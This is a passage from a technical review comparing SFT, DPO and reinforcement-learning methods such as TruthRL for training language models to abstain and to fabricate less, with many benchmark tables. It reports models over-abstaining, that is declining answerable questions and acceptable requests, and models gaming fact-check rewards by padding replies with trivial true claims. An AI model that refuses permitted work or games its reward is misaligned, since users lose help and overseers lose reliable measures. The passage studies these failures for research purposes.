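DPO trained the language model directly on these pairs. The other two preference methods used them to fit a reward model. In best-of-ten sampling, the SFT model generated ten replies and one was chosen using the reward model's scores, with no further training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, trained the language model on the reward model's scores, as in RLHF.

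The table gives correct answers and correct abstentions as shares of all TriviaQA test questions, and the totals add the two. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, tests whether the training carries over to another dataset.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Total, TriviaQA | Total, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
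| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| SFT with a stated confidence level | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 72.3% |

SFT over-abstained, declining 84% of the unknown questions but also 43% of the known ones. It produced fewer correct answers than prompting alone, and only about half as many as the untrained model can give. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured the untrained model's ordinary accuracy on TriviaQA at 54%.

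Compared with SFT, DPO recovered almost 11 points in correct answers but lost nearly 8 in correct abstentions. It declined 70% of the unknown questions, while best-of-ten and PPO each declined 74%. The preference methods therefore corrected much of the over-abstention, but largely by making the model more willing to answer any question. Their net gain over SFT on TriviaQA was two to four points.

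The same willingness was a disadvantage on Natural Questions, where three quarters of the questions were unknown to the model. All three preference methods scored below SFT. The method in the last row had the best result. Cheng and colleagues group it with the preference methods, although it trains by imitation. It combines label sets made with different standards for "known" and puts a confidence level before each question, so that the model learns to be more or less cautious on request.

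With the DPO loss alone, the TriviaQA total was 66.1%, slightly worse than prompting. Adding the SFT loss with a weight of 0.01 raised it to 77.9%. Some of this gain may be a measurement artefact, because the researchers identified abstentions by a fixed sentence, which the model sometimes garbled when trained without the SFT loss.

The mix of preference pairs may also have made the DPO model more likely to answer. After the first round of SFT, the model already declined most unknown questions, so it would have produced fewer wrong answers to use as rejected replies. If this skewed the pairs towards known questions, they would have favoured answering under any training objective.

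Labels made this way suit only the model they were made for. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B-Instruct, its TriviaQA total fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B-chat, the total fell to 61.9%, and the model answered only 9% of the questions correctly. Both sets contained many "I don't know" labels, so the model may have learned to decline more often in general, as well as to decline the wrong questions.

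### What a rejected "I don't know" adds

A model that knows the answer to "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" might reply "Jakarta" 30% of the time, "I don't know" 50% of the time, and "Lion Air is based in Jakarta" 20% of the time. We can treat each reply as a single option with a score, where a higher score means a higher probability.

An SFT step with the target "Jakarta" raises that reply's score in proportion to 0.7, the difference between 1 and its current probability of 0.3. It lowers the scores of the other two replies in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0.2 for the full sentence. SFT therefore discourages the needless abstention, but it discourages every other reply that isn't the target in the same way, including another correct answer. If "I don't know" had a probability of 0.05, the step would lower its score by only a tenth as much.

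A DPO step with "Jakarta" chosen and "I don't know" rejected raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, but doesn't change the score of the full sentence. The pair therefore contains information that the supervised target doesn't, namely that abstaining was a mistake on this question. In a real model the effects are less exact because replies share words and parameters.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT and DPO using the same data and training budget. It tested how often an 8-billion-parameter model gave the better of two legal replies a higher probability. On one test set, the model did so 57% of the time before training, 60% after SFT and 73% after DPO. On another, the figures were 56%, 58% and 92%. These results support the argument about the signal, but the test measures almost exactly what DPO optimises and doesn't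 show what the model would write.

The benefit also depends on which pairs the training includes. Pan and colleagues describe a DPO baseline trained on pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer on questions the model can't answer. They mention no pairs in which "I don't know" is the rejected response on questions it can answer. On one set of known and unknown questions, that baseline cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 69.6%, against more than 87% for the other methods. Pan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to over-abstention. This is a single training run, but the result is consistent with DPO reducing over-abstention only when it is penalised in the training pairs.

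### Adding answerable questions to SFT

Cheng and colleagues' SFT data included answerable questions with their answers as targets, but the model still declined 43% of the questions whose answers it knew. Experiments with CoCoNot are more encouraging.

Brahman and colleagues released CoCoNot in 2024 with their paper *The Art of Saying No*. Its roughly 10,000 refusal examples cover the incomplete and unanswerable requests mentioned earlier, as well as requests that are unsafe, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person. CoCoNot also has a contrast set of about 1,000 preference examples, built on requests that resemble these but are acceptable. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, used the contrast set as SFT targets, which tests whether a model can learn from it by imitation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different training mixtures.

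| SFT data | Incomplete requests declined | Acceptable requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data | 37.7% | 1.3% |
| With CoCoNot refusals | 92.4% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and contrast set | 86.6% | 18.2% |
| The same, with an opening marker | 90.7% | 13.3% |

Training on refusals alone made the model decline almost a third of the acceptable requests. Adding one contrast example for every ten refusals cut that to 18%, but performance on incomplete requests fell by about six points. In the last row, every target reply starts with a marker that labels it as a refusal or a response. The model learns to predict the marker first, so a developer can set how probable the refusal marker must be before the model declines, without relabelling the data.

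In a second, better-balanced experiment, Jain and colleagues wrote about 2,000 questions that the model should decline because they concerned events after its training data or depended on today's date. They also wrote about 2,000 similar questions with explicit past dates, which the model should answer. Training on the refusals alone raised the share of ordinary trivia questions that the model declined from about 0% to 15%. Training with one answerable question for each refusal caused no such rise. SFT can therefore prevent over-abstention if the data contains enough answerable questions that resemble the ones the model should decline.

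This probably worked better than in Cheng and colleagues' experiment because the wording of the questions helps to separate the two groups. A phrase such as "this year" is a clue that the model should decline, whereas trivia questions look the same whether or not the model has learned the answer.

Zhu and colleagues found evidence for this. Questions labelled "I don't know" often had nearly the same internal representation as questions labelled with an answer, so the labels trained the model toward conflicting responses. The labels also become outdated during training. After Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on questions it already answered well, its accuracy rose on 69% of the exam questions it had previously answered correctly less than half the time. A fixed "I don't know" label would then train it to decline questions it was becoming able to answer.

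Their remedy, CRaFT, is still a form of SFT. It discards wrongly answered questions on which the model improves during such a trial round. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than the ordinary labels did, so the raw counts don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that it cures over-abstention. It also produced fewer wrong answers, and often that reduction was larger. On the exam questions, for example, Llama 3's correct answers fell from 64% to 53% and its wrong answers from 22% to 10%. The model was choosing its abstentions better, but it was also abstaining more. Zhu and colleagues trained on four "I don't know" targets for every answer, which may have encouraged the extra abstentions.

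### How the two methods divide the work

SFT seems to be the better way to introduce abstention. Jain and colleagues added the same set of about 2,000 refusals to either the SFT data or the DPO data. Adding them to the SFT data raised the share of time-dependent questions that the model declined from 12% to 67%, whereas with them in the DPO data the model declined only 22%. The test did not measure over-abstention, but its results fit Cheng and colleagues' decision to start with SFT and then use preferences to adjust the model.

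The same pattern appears in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety refusals. SFT made the model's refusals in Hausa more fluent. DPO then cut the refusal rate on harmless requests to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful one. However, 94 to 95% of its refusals were now of low linguistic quality. DPO had rewarded the model for refusing the right requests but not for writing good Hausa.

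DPO does not always improve on SFT, even with good pairs. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports that, in a code-completion task, SFT on only the chosen replies matched or beat the best method that used both chosen and rejected replies, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. This is partly because the model has to stop at the right place, and DPO can reward replies that run on too long. The chosen replies had also been selected against difficult wrong ones, so they already contained much of the useful information.

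Ongoing work on better SFT labels shows the same trade-off. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) aligns SFT data with what the model knows. Its variant that refused most often had the highest recall on unanswerable questions but the lowest precision. Pan and colleagues found that R-Tuning worked well on Qwen3-8B but was the weakest method on Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO with a ternary reward uses no fixed "I don't know" labels, so if the model learns to answer a question during training, it stops being rewarded for abstaining on it.

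## Factual questions with a three-level reward: TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO and the simplest ternary reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this method with seven alternatives, including SFT with "I don't know" labels, imitation of the model's own replies, and two methods that use a reward model.

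The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages attached. Pan and colleagues, who reused the training set, count only 656 questions in it. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts. They ran each method with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, so even the untrained model was allowed to abstain.

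### Building the baselines

Wei and colleagues labelled a question "out-of-knowledge" only if none of 256 sampled replies was correct. This is nearly the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' standard, which counted a question as known only if all ten sampled replies were correct. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 replies will be correct and the question will count as known, even though the model should abstain on it under the ternary reward.

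The imitation baselines differ in what they do with these labels:

- SFT imitates the reference answer to every question, so the model never sees an abstention.
- R-Tuning does the same, except that the target for an out-of-knowledge question is "I don't know".
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) imitates the model's own replies, including their reasoning. Out of 64 samples, Wei and colleagues kept one that ended in the correct answer or, for out-of-knowledge questions, one that ended in "I don't know".

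The other two baselines, RLHF and reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), use a reward model. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLKF, which replaces RLHF's human comparisons with automatic ones. The model answers each question several times. If all the answers are correct, a correct answer ranks above a refusal. If only some are correct, a correct answer ranks above a wrong one. If none are correct, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer. For questions with no known answer, RLKF uses agreement between the samples instead of correctness. A reward model learns first from general preferences for helpful replies and then from these pairs, and PPO trains the language model on the reward model's scores.

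Before TruthRL, Xu and colleagues had also tried rewards of 1, 0 and −1 directly, using PPO and hand-written rules to classify the replies. On arithmetic problems, their Llama 2 model gave 28% correct and 32% wrong answers, which was worse than the 32% correct and 12% wrong with RLKF. Wei and colleagues used newer models, a judge model instead of rules, and GRPO instead of PPO.

### The reward within a group

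Suppose the model samples two replies to a question, a wrong answer and an abstention. Wei and colleagues' binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both replies get −1, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The ternary reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention has an advantage of +1.

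A correct answer in the group can turn this around. The table applies the GRPO formula to a few small groups.

| Replies in the group | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | – | +1 | −1 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention | Either | +1 | −1 | – |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
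| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

With its threshold of one half, the ternary reward discourages abstaining only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, as in the last row. Wei and colleagues' term "anti-abstention" is therefore too broad, because they apply it to every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer. Still, as they expected, abstentions became more common during training in groups without a correct answer and less common in groups with one. Under the binary reward, abstention soon fell to nearly zero in all groups.

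*UCPO* (2026) argues that the normalisation penalises honest expressions of uncertainty, because it makes the advantage of abstaining negative in groups with many correct answers. The advantage is negative only above the threshold, where the reward is meant to favour answering.

Pan and colleagues instead object that the threshold stays at one half however hard the question is. Their method, TIAR, adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of an abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. Like the advantage it modifies, this term is positive when p̂ is below one half and negative when it is above, so TIAR strengthens the existing incentive to abstain or answer without moving the threshold. In a single training run, it had a better abstention F1 than TruthRL on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets.

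### Results on four test sets

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by truthfulness, which they define as the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The table gives the average score over the four test sets, with the correct and wrong percentages in brackets. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Qwen2.5 7B, without |
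|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −16.4 (37.7, 54.1) | −7.9 (38.6, 46.5) | −20.9 (32.1, 53.1) | −38.7 (22.7, 61.4) |
| SFT | −17.8 (41.1, 58.9) | −18.2 (40.9, 59.1) | −50.3 (24.8, 75.2) | −57.4 (21.3, 78.7) |
| RFT | −15.8 (37.7, 53.5) | 11.0 (41.1, 30.2) | −25.1 (31.7, 56.8) | −24.6 (23.8, 48.4) |
| R-Tuning | −8.7 (40.1, 48.8) | 2.1 (37.7, 35.6) | −13.6 (19.9, 33.5) | −1.5 (9.8, 11.3) |
| RLHF | −6.6 (42.9, 49.6) | −3.8 (41.8, 45.6) | −37.1 (20.7, 57.8) | −40.7 (21.8, 62.5) |
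| RLKF | 1.6 (37.0, 35.4) | 12.6 (31.3, 18.7) | −9.8 (24.9, 34.7) | −22.6 (16.5, 39.1) |
| GRPO, binary reward | 4.5 (52.2, 47.7) | −2.3 (47.9, 50.1) | −26.7 (36.7, 63.3) | −42.0 (28.6, 70.6) |
| TruthRL | 25.6 (44.4, 18.8) | 23.1 (37.6, 14.6) | 10.5 (31.0, 20.5) | 5.7 (18.6, 12.9) |

TruthRL had the highest average in every column, by between 7 and 21 points. Ordinary SFT did worse than no fine-tuning. Without documents, it lowered Llama's share of correct answers from 32% to 25% and raised its share of wrong answers from 53% to 75%. A likely cause is that the training targets state facts the model never learned.

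The binary reward produced more correct answers than the ternary one in all four columns, by 6 to 10 points (52.2% against 44.4% for Llama with documents). But the binary run almost never abstained, so it gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions it couldn't answer. Compared with prompting alone, TruthRL gave more correct answers only for Llama with documents. In the other three columns, its share of correct answers was 1 to 4 points lower.

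R-Tuning came closest to TruthRL on Qwen without documents. It gave slightly fewer wrong answers (11.3% against 12.9%) and scored slightly higher on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. However, it declined about four questions in five, and only 46% of the answers it gave were correct. TruthRL answered more often, and 59% of its answers were correct.

RFT is the baseline that best isolates the effect of the training objective, because it imitates replies sampled from the model itself. It hardly changed Llama's score, but it raised Qwen's score with documents by 19 points, about 60% of TruthRL's gain. The rest of the gain reflects more than the switch from imitation to reward, because the two methods also learn to abstain on different questions. RFT imitates an abstention only when all 256 attempts at a question failed, whereas GRPO favours abstaining whenever most attempts fail. An RFT run that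 kept an abstention for every question the model answered correctly less than half the time would separate the two effects, but Wei and colleagues don't report one.

### Offline, iterative and online training

The same difficulty affects the comparison with DPO, which Wei and colleagues ran on Llama with documents. Each training pair set a wrong answer against a preferred reply, which was "I don't know" for out-of-knowledge questions and a correct answer for all others. In the iterative version, they rebuilt the pairs after each round using the latest model's replies.

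| Training | Average truthfulness | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −10.1 | 51.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −4.4 | 48.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −0.1 | 45.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 12.6 | 31.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.0 | 42.8% |
| TruthRL | 25.6 | 18.8% |

With the loss and the way of choosing pairs unchanged, three rounds of fresh replies added almost 23 points to the result of ordinary DPO, but the fourth round took away most of that gain. A developer would have to know when to stop, and choosing round 3 based on these test scores would overstate how well the method works.

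Wei and colleagues conclude that online training is better than offline training, but their DPO preference pairs could also explain the result. If the model gets a question right once in 50 attempts, the DPO data for that question contain a correct answer preferred to a wrong one, and no abstention. GRPO would reward an abstention on that question in most groups. The DPO models' main problem was abstaining too little, as one would expect from such pairs.

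### Adding knowledge labels, and the choice of checker

A "knowledge-enhanced" variant added the out-of-knowledge labels to the reward. On questions with that label, an abstention earned 1 and any other reply earned −1. This raised the binary run's average from 4.5 to 11.7, because the reward now favoured abstaining on some questions, but it lowered the ternary run's average from 25.6 to 23.2.

Wei and colleagues blame the labels, which are fixed before training and so don't reflect what the model learns later. GRPO's arithmetic supports this explanation. In a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, rewards of 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −1. So the labels can change the ternary run only when the model correctly answers a question labelled as one it couldn't answer, and the variant then punishes the correct answer.

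The checker mattered much more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and scored −3.6, which means it gave almost no correct answers and declined everything else. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so answering rarely earned a reward. This collapse into constant abstention can also have other causes. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest that TruthRL otherwise avoids it partly because answering every question does not necessarily lose points on its training data.

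A judge model can still credit a doubtful answer. In one example from the paper, the question is how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model answers 0 because none of its documents says she has won it, and it gets full marks. The answer is correct, but the documents don't establish it. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reward for reasoning quality. One raised the reasoning score from 56.6% to 59.1%, but none improved truthfulness.

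### Harder questions, mathematics and larger models

Wei and colleagues picked out the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these questions and was wrong on the other 15.5%. SFT and binary-reward training were wrong on nearly the whole set.

The paper also evaluates TruthRL on questions that name two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", because these encourage a model to pick one. TruthRL scored 52.4 for truthfulness, against 9.7 for prompting and 6.8 for R-Tuning. Little of the gain over prompting came from abstaining. The abstention rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while the share of correct answers rose from about 50% to 69%. The percentages suggest a set of only about 100 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

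On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, training on factual questions had very different side effects depending on the method.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SFT | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| RFT | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

SFT and R-Tuning both train the model to imitate reference answers, and both nearly destroyed its ability to solve these problems. RFT trains the model to imitate its own reasoning instead, and its score fell by only 3.5 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from imitating replies the model did not generate. TruthRL outperforms RFT here, but by much less than it outperforms R-Tuning.

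The gains also shrink as models get larger. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL raised the scores of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by 22 to 32 points, but raised the score of Qwen2.5 32B, which started much higher, by 11. Llama 3.3 70B's average over the four test sets rose from 22.1 to 29.9, as its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and its correct answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5, since superseded, averaged 36.8, with more correct answers than the trained Llama model but also more wrong ones (28.3%).

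The choice of judge made little difference to the evaluation. When judged by three models from different developers, TruthRL scored 35.6 to 39.7 on CRAG and R-Tuning scored 14.9 to 18.0.

### A score that matches the reward

The truthfulness score gives 1, 0 and −1 to the same outcomes as TruthRL's reward. TruthRL is the only method in the main table whose training directly maximises the score used to rank the methods. The score also favours abstaining on hard questions. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than 23 of the 28 averages for the other methods and higher than TruthRL's own score on MuSiQue in all four columns.

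For Llama with documents, the share of correct answers among those it gave rose from 41% with prompting to 70% with TruthRL. Withholding answers at random would have left this share unchanged, so the gain does not come only from abstaining more often.

The ternary reward also beats the binary reward under quite different scoring. With documents, Llama's rate of correct answers was 7.8 points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary one, and its rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. If abstentions score zero, the ternary reward therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the credit for a correct one. In the other three columns, the break-even penalty is between 0.13 and 0.29 times that credit. For R-Tuning to beat the ternary reward on Qwen without documents, the penalty would have to be about 5.5 times the credit. At that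 penalty, both models would score below zero, which is worse than always abstaining.

The match between score and reward matters more for the claim that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models with three values of this reward and compared them on CRAG. The last column below shows the same models' scores when each abstention earns half a point.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, abstention worth 0 | Score, abstention worth 0.5 |
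|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

When abstentions are worth half a point, the model trained with that reward comes first. Wei and colleagues' result therefore applies only to users who value an abstention exactly midway between a correct and a wrong answer. They recalculated their comparison of TruthRL with other methods using different weights for abstention, and TruthRL stayed ahead, but they did not recalculate their comparison of the three rewards.

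In other studies of refusal, the ranking of methods can also depend on the score. Xu and colleagues measure reliability, which gives abstentions more credit when the model answers often and less when it mostly refuses. By that measure, SFT beat RLKF on arithmetic (61.2 to 56.5) but lost on GSM8K (20.8 to 41.5), where it refused most questions. Subtracting wrong from correct answers reverses both results: RLKF wins on arithmetic by 20.0 to 14.6, and SFT wins on GSM8K by −10.8 to −23.4. For a rerun of TruthRL on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a "truthfulness" of 77.3, which counts every reply except a wrong answer as a success. Correct minus wrong answers for the same run is 1.84. A model that seldom answers can also have a positive score for correct minus wrong answers. In one setting in *KARL* (2026), TruthRL declined 83% of questions, answered 12% correctly and got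 5% wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare methods that answer the same number of questions, so they don't have to choose a value for abstentions. They retrained TruthRL on three models and three question sets without documents. For comparison, they withheld each untrained model's least certain answers until it answered only as many questions as TruthRL did. They measured certainty by sampling ten more replies and checking how often these agreed in meaning.

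TruthRL made fewer errors on average because, among the questions it answered, it corrected more of the original model's answers than it made wrong, by a margin of about 5% of the questions answered. It did not choose its abstentions better than the filter did. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter withheld.

Their reruns also suggest that adjusting the reward for abstaining is a poor way to control how often a model abstains. In theory, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the confidence a model needs before answering from 25% to 75%. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

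## Fabrication in long answers: three kinds of training on the same model

TruthRL gives a single score to a short answer. A longer answer, such as a biography, can contain thirty separate claims, some right and some wrong. A model that declined to write the biography would withhold the right claims too, but it could instead leave out only the claims it is unsure of. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used SFT, DPO and GRPO to try to teach this to two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

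Training on automatic fact-checks began earlier. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ran DPO on pairs of a model's own biographies, preferring the one with the larger share of correct facts. For Llama 2 7B, this cut wrong facts per biography from 5.2 after SFT to 2.0 and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had a model write biographies both unaided and with the help of retrieved documents. The aided biographies were more accurate, but SFT on them made the model less accurate than SFT on the unaided ones, and DPO favouring the aided biographies lowered its accuracy even more.

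### The all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept those that call for checkable facts. Before training, they ran a web search based on an existing answer to each prompt and stored up to ten pages. The binary retrieval-augmented reward then works in four steps:

1. The model writes eight replies to a prompt.
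2. For each reply, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the reply and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The reply earns 0 if the checker finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

The checker is instructed not to treat omissions as errors. Claims that the retrieved passages don't mention also pass, so an invented detail doesn't lower the reward unless a passage contradicts it. The description in the paper's abstract, that a reply earns 1 only if it is "entirely factually correct", is therefore too strong.

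A reply with a single contradiction gets no reward, because partial credit is easy to exploit. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method, splits a reply into claims, looks for evidence on each and calculates the share that the evidence supports. One false claim among twenty lowers that score by only a twentieth, and the model can make up the loss by adding true claims that are trivial or irrelevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of padding in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

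The all-or-nothing rule also favours short replies. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a reply with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21% of the time. The safest reply makes no claims, and "I don't know" receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. This means a = 1 in the threshold formula from the first section, so the threshold is also 1, whatever the penalty for an error. A model that maximised this reward alone would therefore answer only when certain.

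The KL penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the trained model giving informative answers. In one test with a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative replies, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the safe value probably differs between models.

### How the SFT and DPO data were chosen

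For the SFT and DPO baselines, the untrained model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the researchers scored them with VeriScore. SFT trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring reply. DPO used the two replies with the largest gap in score, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%.

These choices limit what either method can teach. If most of the claims in a typical reply are wrong, the best of eight will usually still contain many wrong claims, and SFT trains the model to imitate them. The targets also rarely show the model how to leave out a doubtful claim, unless it happened to do so already. DPO contrasts better replies with worse ones, but the length rule removes most pairs in which the better reply is better because it says less. The researchers added the rule to stop DPO from simply teaching the model to write short answers. The model trained with the binary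 reward, which had no such rule, made fewer than half as many claims in its biographies.

The researchers did not use the binary reward to select SFT or DPO data, because for many prompts all the replies would have received the same score. Comparing the training methods on the same measure of factuality therefore requires their additional GRPO run, which used VeriScore as the reward.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

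In the table, long-form fabrication is the share of claims that the evidence did not support, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about people, places and things that are often obscure. Short-form fabrication is the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt in both short-form tests allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The general skills score is the average score on ten benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge model prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

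| Training | Long-form fabrication | Short-form fabrication | General skills | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

SFT lowered long-form fabrication by 1.0 point, DPO by 8.5 and the binary reward by 24.4. In short answers, the binary reward lowered fabrication by 33 points, while SFT and DPO had little effect. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA are drops in percentage points, equivalent to relative drops of 62% and 43%. On Qwen3-4B, the binary reward cut long-form fabrication from 66.2% to 37.7% and short-form fabrication from 68.7% to 41.9%.

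GRPO lowered fabrication in long answers by 21.3 points when all three methods were measured with VeriScore. That is still a much larger reduction than SFT or DPO achieved, although GRPO also used newly generated replies throughout training and had no limit on differences in length.

SFT and DPO preserved general skills about as well as the binary reward did, so the paper's claim to "keep the skills" matters mainly in comparison with VeriScore, which lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. The researchers stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the benchmarks that measure the preserved skills also helped determine when training ended.

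### What the reward measures

The run with the general judge used the same model and algorithm as the binary-reward run, but the judge rated each reply's overall quality from 0 to 10. Long-form fabrication rose by 3.5 points on Qwen3-8B and by about 2 on Qwen3-4B. In one example from the paper, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail. Lin and colleagues had also found that ordinary preference rewards favour longer, more detailed replies and so encourage false claims.

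Reinforcement learning therefore reduces fabrication only if the reward measures it. The form of the reward also matters, especially for how useful the replies remain. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three alternatives to the binary reward: turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5, counting only contradicted claims as errors, and having the checker rate the whole reply from 0 to 10. All three made the replies less useful than the binary reward did.

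The same point complicates Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' comparison of DPO and GRPO. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about facts before answering, then continued training with either DPO or GRPO. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
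|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO rewarding precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The paper mainly compares DPO with the GRPO run in the last row, which has almost the same precision but a win rate 17 points higher. However, DPO learned from pairs chosen for precision, while that GRPO run was also rewarded for beating the untrained model's reply. With precision as the only reward, GRPO's lead shrinks to about 6 points. Most of the advantage in helpfulness therefore came from adding relevance to the reward, which a developer could also do when choosing DPO pairs.

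### Abstaining, saying less or knowing more

Training with the binary reward cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left only about 4 correct ones, so the model was good at choosing what to leave out. About 5 claims per biography were still wrong or unsupported.

In short answers, it abstained more. The shares below follow from the paper's error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

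| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | Binary reward | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | None | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | Binary reward | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. On PopQA, fewer wrong answers accounted for about 95% of the net increase in abstentions, compared with 78% if the model had withheld answers at random. On GPQA, the figures were about 83% and 51%.

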